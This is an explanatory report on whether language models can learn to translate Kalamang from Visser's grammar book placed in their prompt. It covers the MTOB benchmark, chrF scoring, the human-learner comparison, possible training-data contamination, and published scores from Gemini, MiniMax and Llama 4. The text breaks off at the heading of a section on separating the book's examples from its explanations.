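# Learning to translate Kalamang from one grammar book in context

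## Kalamang, its grammar book, and how translations are scored

Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from a vast body of text to continue whatever text they receive. Since 2023, researchers have used Kalamang to test whether such a model can translate a language that was absent from its training if its prompt includes that language's grammar book. Models translate far better with the book than without it. But in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) traced nearly all of the gain in the models they tested to the book's translated example sentences. They found no evidence that its explanations of grammar helped with translation.

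The question applies to many languages besides Kalamang. More than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar, but most lack the large collections of translated text that translation software normally learns from.

### The language and its documentation

People speak Kalamang in two villages, Mas and Antalisa, on the largest of the Karas Islands, just off the western coast of New Guinea. In 2019, the linguist Eline Visser went through the households name by name with two villagers and counted 134 fluent and 56 non-fluent speakers (*A grammar of Kalamang*, 2022). Nobody born after 1990 is fluent, and parents now raise their children in Papuan Malay. Linguists class Kalamang as Papuan, a term for languages of the New Guinea region that are not Austronesian. It belongs to the Greater West Bomberai family, which also includes Iha and Mbaham on the nearby mainland and a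 group of languages around Timor.

These facts make Kalamang convenient for testing whether a model can learn from documentation. NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* adds that Kalamang has no close relative with many speakers, so a model cannot rely on a similar language, and that it uses the Latin alphabet, which models process easily. However, speakers constantly mix in Malay, and a model that has learned Indonesian will recognise a word like *guru*, 'teacher'. This seems to help only a little. In one test sentence about two fibre boats, a model without any reference material got the borrowed word for fibre and a person's name right, and made up the rest.

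Nearly everything written about the language comes from Visser's fieldwork. She spent 23 weeks on the island over four trips between 2015 and 2019 and transcribed about 15.5 hours of speech. Her grammar has 547 numbered pages, including its word list and indexes. Her dictionary has about 2,700 headwords by her count, though the word list that Aycock and colleagues used in their experiments has 3,813 entries. One of her consultants, Fajaria Yarkuran, filled notebooks with 1,849 example sentences for the dictionary while Visser was away. In total, about 3,300 Kalamang sentences have English translations, roughly 1,200 of them in the grammar. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, including Visser, built the benchmark, or standard test, from this material.

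### What a reference grammar contains

A reference grammar describes a language's structure for readers who already know linguistics. Visser wrote hers for scholars and arranged it by topic: sounds, the parts of words, nouns, pronouns, verbs, clauses, and later the structure of stories and how to curse. It has no exercises and does not progress from easy to hard, whereas a textbook would start with greetings and a few useful verbs, leave the irregular ones for later, and make the learner practise. Some fifty pages cover sounds, stress and intonation, and most of that does not help with translating written sentences.

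The grammar book also leaves some questions open. A Kalamang speaker can express possession with a suffix on the noun, a separate pronoun, or both, and Visser writes that she cannot tell from her data what determines the choice. A textbook author would teach only the suffix, the most common option. The closest thing to a learner's chapter is an eighteen-page overview near the front, for which Visser simplified many of the examples.

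Most of the book's examples take the form of an interlinear gloss. This is one of the earliest:

| *bal* | *se* | *sor=at* | *koraru* |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | IAM | fish=OBJ | bite |

The top line is the Kalamang, cut into its meaningful pieces. Under each piece stands its meaning or, where the piece does a grammatical job, an abbreviation for that job. A free translation closes the example: 'The dog has bitten the fish.'

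A plain list of parallel sentences gives a reader only each sentence and its translation, such as *Bal se sorat koraru*, 'The dog has bitten the fish.' It doesn't show which of the four Kalamang words match which of the six English ones. Visser's *Kalamang dictionary* has *Kahamin sorat paruak, bal se mat nan*, which means that the bird dropped the fish and the dog ate it. Both sentences contain *sorat* and *bal se*, and both mention a fish and a dog, so a reader who compares them might match *sorat* with 'fish' and *bal se* with 'the dog'. Given enough sentences, a patient reader can learn a lot this way, but will also pick up mistakes. For example, the word for 'fish' is *sor*, and *sorat* is the form used when the fish is the thing bitten or dropped.

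The gloss clears this up by separating *sor* from *=at* and labelling *=at* as the object marker. The equals sign shows that *=at* is a clitic, a short form that attaches to a neighbouring word. The gloss also separates *bal* from *se*, which it labels IAM for "iamitive", a marker close in meaning to 'already'. Glosses are a tool for trained linguists, and a reader has to look up IAM in the list of abbreviations. A gloss also covers only one sentence, so it doesn't show whether every object takes *=at* or where *se* would go in a longer sentence.

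For that the reader needs the explanations, and they are somewhere else. The sentence stands on page 28, in a passage about how Visser collected her data, where its only purpose is to illustrate a label for one type of recording. The rules that account for it begin about ten pages later, in the overview. The section on *=at* starts on page 175 and the one on aspect markers such as *se* on page 353. Put together, they come to something like this:

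- The verb comes last, after the subject and the object. Kalamang marks the object and leaves the subject bare.
- *Se* follows the subject. Kalamang has no tense, so the 'has bitten' of the translation rests on *se* and on the context.
- There are no articles. 'A dog has bitten a fish' would do just as well.
- *=at* goes at the end of the whole object phrase, wherever the noun may be. In *ma ror cicaun=at pue*, 'he hits the small tree', it sits on *cicaun*, 'small', and *ror*, 'tree', stays bare.

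A reader who concluded from *sorat* that nouns take *-at* would get 'small tree' wrong. They would also get 'pig' wrong, because consonants such as *p* weaken between vowels, so *pep*, 'pig', plus *=at* becomes *pewat*. A reader could learn both facts from the right examples alone, which is part of why the separate value of the explanations is hard to measure.

### Material in the prompt, and knowledge put to use

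In-context learning leaves a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, unchanged. The user puts reference material into the prompt and the model draws on it while producing the answer, but later answers don't benefit unless the material is supplied again. Aycock and colleagues' prompts introduce and supply a word list, a set of parallel sentences or the text of the grammar, then give the sentence to translate and require a guess. Without the material, the same prompt is a zero-shot test. Using a whole book requires a long-context model, one whose prompt can hold upward of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), because the prepared text of the Kalamang grammar alone comes to about 99,000 words. Fine-tuning changes the weights. A training program gives the model a Kalamang sentence, compares the model's output with the correct English, adjusts the weights to make the correct version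 a little more likely, and repeats this over the whole collection. Afterwards the model can translate without the book in the prompt, though how well depends on the training. Parallel sentences suit fine-tuning because each pair contains an input and its correct output, whereas someone has to decide what the model should do with a paragraph about object markers.

This rests on an older distinction between declarative knowledge and skill. Declarative knowledge is knowing a rule, for instance that *=at* closes the object phrase. Skill is getting *=at* right in sentence after sentence while also finding the words and keeping track of who did what. People can know a language's rules without being able to use them fluently. Visser wrote the standard description of Kalamang but by her own account never managed more than small talk in it; she and her consultants worked mostly in Papuan Malay. Conversation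 is a harder test than translating with the book open, so her case shows that the gap exists but not how wide it would be for a translator. Explanation does seem to help people turn knowledge into skill. Aycock and colleagues treat translation as a kind of problem-solving and cite education research finding that people learn such tasks more efficiently from worked examples, with the reasoning spelled out, than from discovering the pattern unaided. A grammar full of glossed and explained sentences resembles a book of worked examples, so by analogy one would expect its explanations to improve translation when included in the prompt.

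### chrF and chrF++

Proficient Kalamang speakers are hard to recruit as judges, so the experiments rely heavily on automatic scores. The usual ones are chrF, which Maja Popović proposed in 2015, and chrF++, her 2017 extension of it. Both compare a translation with a reference translation, which the testers treat as correct.

To compute chrF, a program removes the spaces and cuts both texts into overlapping runs of characters, of every length from one to six. For each length it works out two fractions. Precision is the share of the translation's runs that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the translation. The program averages each fraction over the six lengths, which gives P and R, and combines them:

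chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The number β sets how much more recall matters than precision. The standard choice is 2, which makes the formula 100 × 5PR / (4P + R). This is a weighted harmonic mean in which recall has four times the weight of precision, though people usually describe it as counting recall twice as heavily.

A small case shows the effect. Let the reference be "dogs" and the translation "dog", and use only single characters and pairs.

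| | In "dog" | In "dogs" | Shared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 3 (d, o, g) | 4 (d, o, g, s) | 3 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| Pairs | 2 (do, og) | 3 (do, og, gs) | 2 | 2/2 | 2/3 |

P is 1, and R is the average of 3/4 and 2/3, or about 0.708. The score is 100 × 5 × 1 × 0.708 / (4 + 0.708), or 75.2. If the roles are swapped, so that the reference is "dog" and the translation is "dogs", P falls to 0.708, R rises to 1, and the score is 92.4. Leaving out the "s" therefore lowers the score more than three times as much as adding it.

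chrF++ keeps the six character lengths and adds single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so that it averages over eight counts instead of six. Aycock and colleagues prefer it because it takes some account of word order. Tanzer and colleagues used plain chrF, which means that a score from one study cannot simply go next to a score from the other.

A translation can get a high chrF score even when its word order reverses the meaning. Suppose the reference is 'The dog has bitten the fish' and the translation is 'The fish has bitten the dog'. Without capitals and the full stop, every character matches, and so do 20 of the 21 character pairs. Longer sequences match less often, down to 10 out of 17 for sequences of six characters. The chrF score is 83.4. The chrF++ score, which also counts words and word pairs, is slightly higher at 85.1, because all six words and four of the five word pairs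 match.

In the other direction, suppose a model translating the English into Kalamang drops the object marker and writes *bal se sor koraru* instead of *bal se sorat koraru*. This is the kind of grammatical mistake that the explanations should prevent, but the word order still suggests who bit whom. The translation's chrF score is 66.4, so chrF takes off about twice as many points for two missing letters as for a reversed meaning. These texts are very short, and such oddities will partly even out over a whole test set. But neither score measures meaning or grammar directly, and a model could gain several points by finding more of the right words without getting better at putting them together.

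Even a completely wrong translation earns some points, because it shares letters with the reference translation. One test sentence means 'He has a kidney-disease.' With no reference material, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash translated it as 'You are very kind', which shares eight of its fourteen letters with the reference translation, and the pair "ki". Zero-shot translations of all 100 test sentences averaged 12.7 on chrF++ into English and 11.0 into Kalamang, so in practice the scale starts at roughly 11 to 13. Aycock and colleagues also put the same sentences into Dutch, German, French and Spanish to test the model on languages it knows, and they judge anything under 50 to be far below what it achieves in those languages. They cite a finding by Tom Kocmi and colleagues that two systems must differ by about 3 points on chrF before more than 90 per cent of people agree on which is better, so small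 differences call for caution.

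## The Kalamang benchmark and its human comparison

Garrett Tanzer, Mirac Suzgun, Eline Visser, Dan Jurafsky and Luke Melas-Kyriazi released their Kalamang benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), in 2023. The model's prompt contains documentation of Kalamang and a sentence to translate, either from Kalamang into English or from English into Kalamang. A program uses chrF to score the answer against the translation in Visser's data. The model translates each sentence separately, with the same documentation and no record of its earlier answers.

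The team had the Kalamang-speaking community's permission to use the data, according to NLP News. Later researchers who use the benchmark rely on that permission, and Aycock and colleagues write that they assume the community still consents.

### What goes into the prompt

The benchmark's name is slightly misleading, because it includes more than a book. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025), a paper on compressing long documents into a small trained memory, describes the grammar, a word list and a separate set of parallel sentences. It also describes two shorter extracts that Tanzer's team prepared for its first experiments, when few models could fit the whole text in context.

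| Material | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full grammar | Visser's book | 484,000 tokens |
| Long extract | The chapters that Tanzer's team judged most important for translation | About 100,000 tokens |
| Medium extract | The overview chapter, a table of morphemes (the smallest meaningful pieces of words) and the complete word list | About 50,000 tokens |
| Word list | Kalamang words with part of speech and an English description | 3,813 entries in Aycock and colleagues' version |
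| Parallel sentences | Kalamang sentences with English translations | 375 pairs |

Studies that put "the grammar book" in the prompt may have used very different texts. Eyuboglu and colleagues' standard prompt combined the medium extract with the 375 sentence pairs, because the long extract, the pairs and the word list together would not fit in the context window of the Llama 3 models they were testing. *SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026), a paper on training models to retain written instructions, puts the combined length of the grammar book and the parallel examples at about 50,000 tokens, which suggests that it also used the medium extract. That prompt includes the overview of the grammar but not the detailed chapters on, say, object marking or aspect. Reported lengths of the full text also differ. Aycock and colleagues count 99,579 words in theirs and say it needs a context of more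 than 200,000 tokens, less than half of Eyuboglu and colleagues' figure. Differences in how each team cleaned the text and in how each model splits words into tokens could both contribute.

For models with short context windows, Tanzer's team also selected a few relevant examples. For each word in the sentence, a program looks for reference sentences containing similar words. It measures similarity by the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of letters that two words share in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Sorat*, the object form of 'fish', shares three letters, *s-o-r*, with its dictionary form *sor*, but it also shares three, *o-r-a*, with *koraru*, 'bite'. So the method can find the right word without using any grammar, but here the raw length of the match doesn't distinguish it from an unrelated word. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen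 Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) still selects examples this way, after early trials found that it worked better than comparing words by their learned numerical representations.

The test has 50 sentences in each direction. The two sets contain different sentences, so Aycock and colleagues could merge them into one set of 100. Šnajdr and colleagues list 750 training pairs and 100 test pairs, which matches the other counts if they count each training pair twice, once in each direction.

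The 375 training pairs and the test sentences come from one split of the same collection, so they probably resemble each other more than either resembles the examples in the grammar. When Aycock and colleagues added about 400 such pairs to a prompt that already contained the whole grammar and word list, the score rose by 5.4 points for translation into Kalamang and 6.5 for translation into English. A good score with all the materials therefore can't be credited entirely to learning from the book, because it comes partly from having sentences much like those in the test.

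### The human learner

Tanzer, who knew no Kalamang beforehand, provided the human comparison himself. He read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks, during which he could consult the parallel sentences and the internet. Researchers usually compare translation systems with professional or native translators, but NLP News points out that this standard may be out of reach for anyone who has only the documentation.

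All the language models the team tested in 2023 did worse than the human learner. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best among them. NLP News reports this ranking but not the scores. The human learner started with no knowledge of Kalamang and used much the same documents, so his better result shows at least that the materials held more usable information than those models extracted.

How far the human comparison can be taken depends on whether Tanzer and the models had the same task. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) describes him as a non-speaker with access to the same materials, but a person who can search the internet has somewhat more than that. He also had weeks, while a model answers at once. The model's advantage is that it has every page of its prompt available for every sentence. Ten hours for a 547-page book is little more than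 a minute a page, so if Tanzer covered all of it, he can't have absorbed most of the detail and must have spent a good part of his work looking things up.

Aycock and colleagues object more specifically that Tanzer may have learned from the test items themselves. Two of the sentences they print show how that could happen. One begins *Camat mu lukta*, 'Camat and family came', and another begins *Kalamang esun mu*, 'Kalamang's father's family'. On its own *mu* means 'they', so a beginner might stumble over it in either sentence. Someone who has seen it follow a person twice is more likely to guess that it means the person's family or group, and can go back and correct the earlier answer. A model that gets each sentence in a fresh prompt can't do this. Reading the Kalamang test sentences would also give a learner extra examples of the language before writing any. Nobody has measured how much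 Tanzer gained from this. He didn't have the correct translations to check his answers against, so the effect may have been small, but it would have raised his score and not the models'.

The human score also comes from one person, Tanzer, who helped build the benchmark and later rated translations by Google's Gemini 1.5 alongside his own. Another learner with the same ten hours might have scored several points higher or lower. Tanzer was not a fluent speaker, so "human-level" on this benchmark means scoring as well as he did after a few weeks of practice.

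### How much fifty sentences can show

Test sets for translation usually have 500 to 1,000 sentences or more. With 50, a handful of lucky or unlucky sentences can move the result. Suppose that a system's scores on single sentences vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, but not an extreme one for such short texts. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of sentences:

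| Test sentences | Standard error | Approximate 95 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 | ± 5.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | ± 3.9 |
| 1,012 | 0.6 | ± 1.2 |

The last row is the size of FLORES, a standard test that Aycock and colleagues used for Nepali and Guarani. The calculation is rough because chrF programs often pool the counts from all sentences instead of averaging sentence scores. Part of the noise also cancels when two systems translate the same sentences, since a hard sentence lowers both scores. Still, with only 50 test sentences, the choice of sentences could easily produce a difference of 3 chrF points, which is about what it takes for nearly everyone to agree that one system is better.

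Aycock and colleagues also judge the sentences to be easy. The seven they print are three to thirteen Kalamang words long. The test sentences appear in Visser's online dictionary, where examples illustrate individual words, which may be why many are short and depend on a single unusual noun. A translator who finds *kaleun* in the word list knows most of what *Ma kaleuna ning*, 'He has a kidney-disease', means. Asawa and colleagues say that the benchmark emphasises memorisation more than reasoning that combines several rules. That seems fair for sentences like this one, but less so for the longer ones.

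Aycock and colleagues used Google Translate to make versions of the test in languages that Gemini 1.5 Flash knows. The model's scores on these versions show roughly what a competent translator would score. From German into English, it scored 67.1 on chrF++ without reference material. Their best result from Kalamang into English, with any prompt, was 46.6. They take the gap as a sign that the test is weak and the Kalamang scores are low.

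The low Kalamang scores are easy to interpret. The 67.1 from German is weaker evidence that the sentences are easy, because the same model scored 65.2 from Nepali into English on the harder FLORES sentences. The scoring may explain more of the result. A short sentence has several good translations, but the reference contains only one, and a different choice of words lowers the score a lot when there are only five or six of them. The German test is also a little artificial, since a machine wrote the German and machine translations tend to be literal and easy to translate back. The 67.1 does provide a rough top for the scale. Into English, a model that knows no Kalamang scores about 13 and one that knows the language well might score about 67, which puts 46.6 a little over 60 per cent of the way up.

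Some points are lost for reasons other than poor knowledge of Kalamang, because a single sentence without context gives a translator little basis for choosing between readings. The pronoun *ma* covers both 'he' and 'she'. For the sentence about the kidney disease, Gemini with the whole grammar book wrote 'He/She is not sick'. The 'not' is a real mistake, but 'He/She' is a correct translation of the pronoun and loses points because the reference has 'He'. In *Camat mu lukta*, the reference treats *Camat* as a person's name, while the model with the book in its prompt wrote 'District Officer', which is what *camat* means in Indonesian.

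The materials also lack some of the words needed for the test. The 100 reference translations and source sentences contain 374 distinct Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues' fullest collection of book sentences, word list and training pairs includes 281 of them, a vocabulary coverage of 75 per cent. Only exact forms count, so *sorat* would be missing from a prompt that had only *sor*. A grammar ought to help here, because a translator who knows the rule for objects can build *sorat* from *sor*. Other missing words may be names or terms that no rule can produce.

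It is hard to judge the quality of the translations from their scores. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on language about language, calls translations into English from Kalamang and other poorly documented languages "almost usable" at chrF++ scores between 25 and 55. Gemini with the whole grammar book averaged 34.4 into English, well within that range. One test sentence means 'This is blood medicine for mothers, when they have given birth they drink this.' The model translated it as 'This is the blood of a woman who has given birth to a child.' Aycock and colleagues credit this translation with most of the meaning. However, it leaves out the medicine and the fact that mothers drink it, which a reader would most want to know. Their selection of examples is too small to establish how common such errors are, but it suggests that "almost usable" is generous for the lower half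 of the range.

Reading more of the output would settle some of these questions. Rashid (2026), who proposes a way of studying language learning with ciphers, complains that this line of research mostly tests translation into English and scores it by string matching, and that researchers seldom inspect the results by hand. For Kalamang, this is because Aycock and colleagues don't speak the language, so they could compare English translations with the references but could not judge Kalamang sentences.

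### Is Kalamang still unseen?

The benchmark depends on models having been trained on almost no Kalamang. This was a reasonable assumption when Tanzer's team chose the language, but it was never certain. The test sentences have been on the web since November 2020, in Visser's dictionary and in the online repository that holds its data, and her grammar has been free to download since January 2022. Anyone collecting web text for a model after those dates could have picked up both.

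Papers about the benchmark add to the problem. Aycock and colleagues' paper includes seven test sentences with their translations, and Šnajdr and colleagues' paper includes the English references for two more.

Researchers usually check for earlier exposure with zero-shot tests. A model that had memorised the test translations and could produce them on request would score very high with no documentation in the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash and newer small models score far lower than that and cannot translate Kalamang unaided. Gemini 1.5 Flash scores 11 to 13 on chrF++, near the bottom of the scale. On plain chrF, Šnajdr and colleagues report 14.7 into Kalamang for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 2025 model with about four billion weights, and 14.9 for the slightly older and smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

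That is a weaker claim than saying the models' training data contained no Kalamang. Šnajdr and colleagues ran the same zero-shot test with translation into Guarani, which has millions of speakers and a good deal of text online, and Qwen3-4B-Base scored 12.6. The sentences were different, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But a small model can evidently do as badly in a language that was very probably in its training data as in one that supposedly wasn't.

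Fine-tuning results also indicate how much exposure to Kalamang a model could have had and still score low. Aycock and colleagues trained Gemini on the roughly 1,200 parallel sentences from the grammar and tested it with no documentation in the prompt. Its scores rose only to 20.2 into Kalamang and 19.3 into English. If training only on Kalamang sentence pairs has so modest an effect, a few copies of the dictionary among trillions of words of other text might barely change a zero-shot score. The largest models also tend to memorise more of their training text than small ones, so the scores of models with three or four billion weights can't rule out prior exposure in the frontier models of 2026.

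Aycock and colleagues accept that models may have seen the test set but argue that this doesn't undermine their results, because they compare the same model with and without the book, and anything it memorized is available both times. This argument is mostly convincing, but it wouldn't hold for material the model had memorized too weakly to recall without the right words in the prompt. The book would then improve the model's translations by helping it recall what it had already learned.

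Comparisons with Tanzer are less protected against prior exposure to Kalamang, because they use a model's total score, which includes any benefit from Kalamang learned in training. New sentences collected from Kalamang speakers and kept off the web would test for such exposure directly. If a model did much worse on them than on equally difficult sentences from the dictionary, it had probably seen the dictionary in training. But such a set gets harder to collect every year, because the fluent speakers are few and ageing.

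## The whole book in the prompt: Gemini 1.5 and later models

On 15 February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepted prompts of up to a million tokens. Its predecessor, Gemini 1.0, accepted only 32,000, too few even for the 50,000-token extract from the Kalamang grammar. The whole book could fit in the new model's prompt, even by the highest published count of 484,000 tokens. Google used the Kalamang benchmark to show what a model could do with such a long prompt. Few outsiders could repeat the test at first, because the standard version of the model accepted only 128,000 tokens and Google limited the million-token version to a private preview.

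### Google's claim

Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Our next-generation model* (2024) that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a grammar manual for Kalamang, learns to translate from English into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". The claim covers only translation into Kalamang. The person is Tanzer, a learner rather than a speaker of the language, and "similar" is too vague to show whether Tanzer or the model did better.

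Others soon made stronger claims. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation in Gemini 1.5* (2024) reports that Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google Research and Google DeepMind, drew attention to the result on X with the words "In context language learning from a single grammar book!" Learning a language involves much more than translating single sentences into it, and the prompt also included a dictionary, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The same article says the model translated in both directions at a learner's level, which is more than Pichai and Hassabis wrote.

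NLP News called the result close to human level and said the big improvement was in translation from English into Kalamang. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* says that the models in both Tanzer's and Google's experiments did a non-trivial job but failed to match the human. Both accounts can be true, since a model can come close to Tanzer without matching him. With only 50 sentences in each direction, a small gap either way would mean little.

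The direction probably matters more. When Tanzer translates into English, he is writing a language he has mastered, and he can often use common sense to fill in the parts of a Kalamang sentence he doesn't understand. When he translates into Kalamang, he has to look up or build nearly every word, and he has no intuition for whether the result sounds right. So it would not be surprising if a model matched him at translating into Kalamang first, partly because writing Kalamang is hard for any beginner.

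The comparison with Tanzer also depends on the model having learned Kalamang from the prompt and not in training, as Google's researchers argue in a passage that Slator quotes. Otherwise, the model and Tanzer would not have learned from the same content.

### The learner as judge

One sceptic on X, whom Slator also quotes, called the claim extremely dubious. He pointed out that only about 200 people could judge the translations and asked whether Google had consulted them. The rater was not one of them. Aycock and colleagues point out that Google had the human learner rate both the model's translations and his own Kalamang translations, which could bias the evaluation.

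Tanzer may have favoured his own answers. He had spent weeks on these sentences and would probably have recognised his work even without a name on it. If he did favour it, the model's ratings were too low relative to his, and Google's claim would be cautious. He might also have favoured the model's answers in an effort to be fair.

The rater and the model had also learned from the same documents. Visser's book doesn't settle when a speaker marks possession with the suffix, the pronoun or both. Suppose that Tanzer and the model both use only the suffix where a speaker would use both markers. Tanzer would have no reason to mark down a translation that agrees with his own. If the model instead copies a correct but rare form from a page he has forgotten, he may count it as a mistake. Where they share a misunderstanding, both get higher ratings than a speaker would give them. This makes the two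 look more alike and weakens the evidence that they are at a similar level.

Ratings of English translations suffer less from this, because the rater can compare the model's English with the English reference. He needs little Kalamang to notice when the translation of a sentence about medicine doesn't mention medicine. Google's claim leaves out translation into English, where his ratings are most reliable.

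In Google's defence, better raters are hard to find. Someone who has studied the grammar can at least notice when a translation says the fish bit the dog instead of the dog bit the fish, an error that barely changes the chrF score. And chrF doesn't depend on Tanzer's opinion, so each measure is a partial check on the other. A second rater who didn't know where each translation came from would still have helped. Visser, who co-wrote the benchmark and knows far more about Kalamang than Tanzer did, seems an obvious candidate.

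### Scores in later model reports

After Google's announcement, other developers began to report Kalamang scores for their own long-context models. The fullest comparison is in *MiniMax-01* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Each prompt contained text from the grammar and the 375 parallel sentences. The half-book prompt was about 81,000 tokens long, and the full-book prompt about 133,000.

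The report uses chrF for translation into Kalamang and BLEURT for translation into English. BLEURT scores come from a model trained to predict how highly people would rate a translation against the reference, and BLEURT penalizes changes in wording less than chrF does. Because the two halves of the table use different scales, scores in one half are not comparable with scores in the other.

| Model | Into Kalamang (chrF): no material | Half book | Full book | Into English (BLEURT): no material | Half book | Full book |
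|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 54.3 | – | 33.2 | 58.3 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 | 31.4 | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (002) | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 | 32.0 | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 12.2 | 49.5 | 53.3 | 33.8 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen-Long | 16.6 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 30.1 | 53.1 | 32.2 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 33.7 | 57.1 | 58.0 |

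The Gemini 1.5 Pro in this table is a later version than the one Google announced in February 2024. It has the highest full-book score in both directions. But with half the book and the sentence pairs in the prompt, every model gained 32 to 46 points when translating into Kalamang, and the top three scored within a point of each other.

MiniMax's "full book" prompt may not contain the whole book. The company's researchers write that the model learns from parts of a grammar book, and 133,000 tokens is well below the published counts for Visser's whole text. The "full book" may well be the long extract that Tanzer's team prepared. The two prompt lengths differ by 52,000 tokens, so if the shorter prompt held exactly half of the book text and everything else stayed the same, the book text came to about 104,000 tokens, which is very close to the length of that extract. This estimate is approximate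 because the figures are rounded and different models split text into tokens differently.

MiniMax's researchers emphasize the gain over the score with no material. By that measure, their model ranks first for translation into Kalamang, gaining 45.7 points from half the book against 44.4 for GPT-4o, but it ranks fourth by actual score. Its large gain owes a lot to its starting score of 6.0, the lowest in the table. A low starting score doesn't show skill, because a model with no material can only guess, and a long guess in something resembling Indonesian will share more letters with the reference than a short or evasive answer. The researchers' explanation is that the other models had probably seen relevant Kalamang data in training. They base this on their own model's training data, which did contain Kalamang-related content, but only a very small amount.

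Meta's *Llama 4* page gives scores for two models, Maverick and Scout. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page lists chrF as the measure for both translation directions.

| Model | Into Kalamang: half book | Full book | Into English: half book | Full book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.0 | 50.8 | 46.4 | 46.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42.2 | 39.7 | 36.6 | 36.3 |

Maverick's score of 54.0 is close to GPT-4o's 54.3, but the prompts may have been quite different. Microsoft's page has no half-book scores for the older Llama 3 models and gives their context window of 128,000 tokens as the reason. MiniMax's half-book prompt of 81,000 tokens would have fitted into that window, so Meta's was perhaps much longer. Meta also describes its tests as "0 shot", which normally means that the prompt contains no solved examples. Each of the 375 sentence pairs is in effect a solved example,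 and whether Meta included them could easily change the score by several points. Meta says the figures come from internal runs, so these details are hard to check.

Both Llama models score higher when translating into Kalamang than into English, although they are fluent in English and have almost no proficiency in Kalamang. This doesn't mean that their Kalamang is better, because the two directions use different sentences and a model writing English has more ways to depart from the reference. A model writing Kalamang has only one word list to choose from, so it will often pick the same word as the reference because the list has no alternative.

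Developers seem to have lost some interest in the benchmark since then. For its later M1 model, MiniMax reports scores on two other long-context tests, OpenAI-MRCR and LongBench-v2, but no separate Kalamang score. In the first, a model has to find the right one among many similar requests in a long conversation and repeat the answer to it. The second has questions about long documents, conversations and code. Some of its questions involve translating unfamiliar languages, including Kalamang, but the overall score doesn't show how a model did on those. The models in the two tables above all date from 2025 or earlier, so the frontier models of 2026 might score higher with the same book.

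### Reading a long prompt and learning a grammar

To translate using a grammar book, a model must at least be able to find the relevant passages among 100,000 tokens or more and apply them to a new sentence. A chrF score does not measure these abilities separately.

Google tested the ability to find information separately, with a "needle in a haystack" test, in which testers hide a sentence containing a particular fact in a long text and ask the model for that fact. Pichai and Hassabis report that Gemini 1.5 Pro found the sentence 99 per cent of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. To translate a Kalamang sentence, a model must look up every word, often under a different form from the one it needs, and then combine the words in the right order. A high score on Kalamang translation is therefore better evidence that a model can use what it reads than a perfect score on the needle test.

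A good translation score with the whole book in the prompt is weaker evidence that the model has learned any grammar. A model could build *pewat*, the object form of *pep*, 'pig', from Visser's rules, or it could copy the word from an example sentence, and the score would be the same. Only a model that applies the rules could produce the object form of a noun that never appears as an object in the book, and a longer prompt leaves fewer such nouns because it contains more examples to copy.

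The half-book and full-book scores give some indirect evidence of whether the models learn Kalamang grammar from Visser's chapters. Seven of the models in the two tables have chrF scores into Kalamang for both lengths. With the full book, three of them scored between 2.0 and 4.2 points higher, and the other four scored up to 3.2 points lower. On average, the extra text added about 0.2 points. Those of the seven in MiniMax's table had gained around 37 points from the first half of the book and the sentence pairs. Single differences of this size could be chance with so few test sentences, and all seven models translated the same ones, so their results are not fully independent. Still, the second half of the book would probably have helped more if the models were learning the grammar from it.

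There are innocent explanations. If the remaining half was the first half, it included Visser's overview of the main rules, and the later chapters cover material that short sentences seldom need. A human learner might not gain much from them either. But a person can skip unhelpful chapters, while a model processes the whole prompt for every sentence, and the extra text can make its translations worse. This might explain Maverick's drop from 54.0 to 50.8.

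Qwen-Long's results are the strangest. Its score for translation into English fell from 53.1 with half the book to 32.2 with all of it, barely above its score with no material. Its score into Kalamang fell by only 2.5 points, so it could evidently still use the material. A technical fault, such as answers in the wrong format, seems at least as likely a cause as an inability to read the book. Either way, the drop doesn't reflect how well the model learns grammar, because fifty thousand more tokens of grammar can't have made Kalamang that much harder to understand.

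A large context window doesn't guarantee that a model will use its contents well. Scout accepts 10 million tokens and Maverick only one million, yet Maverick scores about 10 to 12 points higher in every condition. MiniMax's researchers tracked their model's score for translating into Kalamang during the stage of training that extended its context. The score gradually rose, which they take as a sign of growing in-context learning ability. Since the training data contained so little Kalamang, the model probably got better at using its prompt. But it could have done so by finding words and similar sentences more reliably, without any change in how it used the book's explanations.

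NLP News proposed comparing the long-prompt result with two cheaper methods: fine-tuning, and retrieval, where a program selects a few relevant passages for each sentence. If a model did as well with a few well-chosen examples as with the entire grammar, there would be little reason to credit its score to the grammar as a whole. Aycock and colleagues tested this more directly by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash only the book's examples or only its explanations.

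## Separating the book's examples from its explanations

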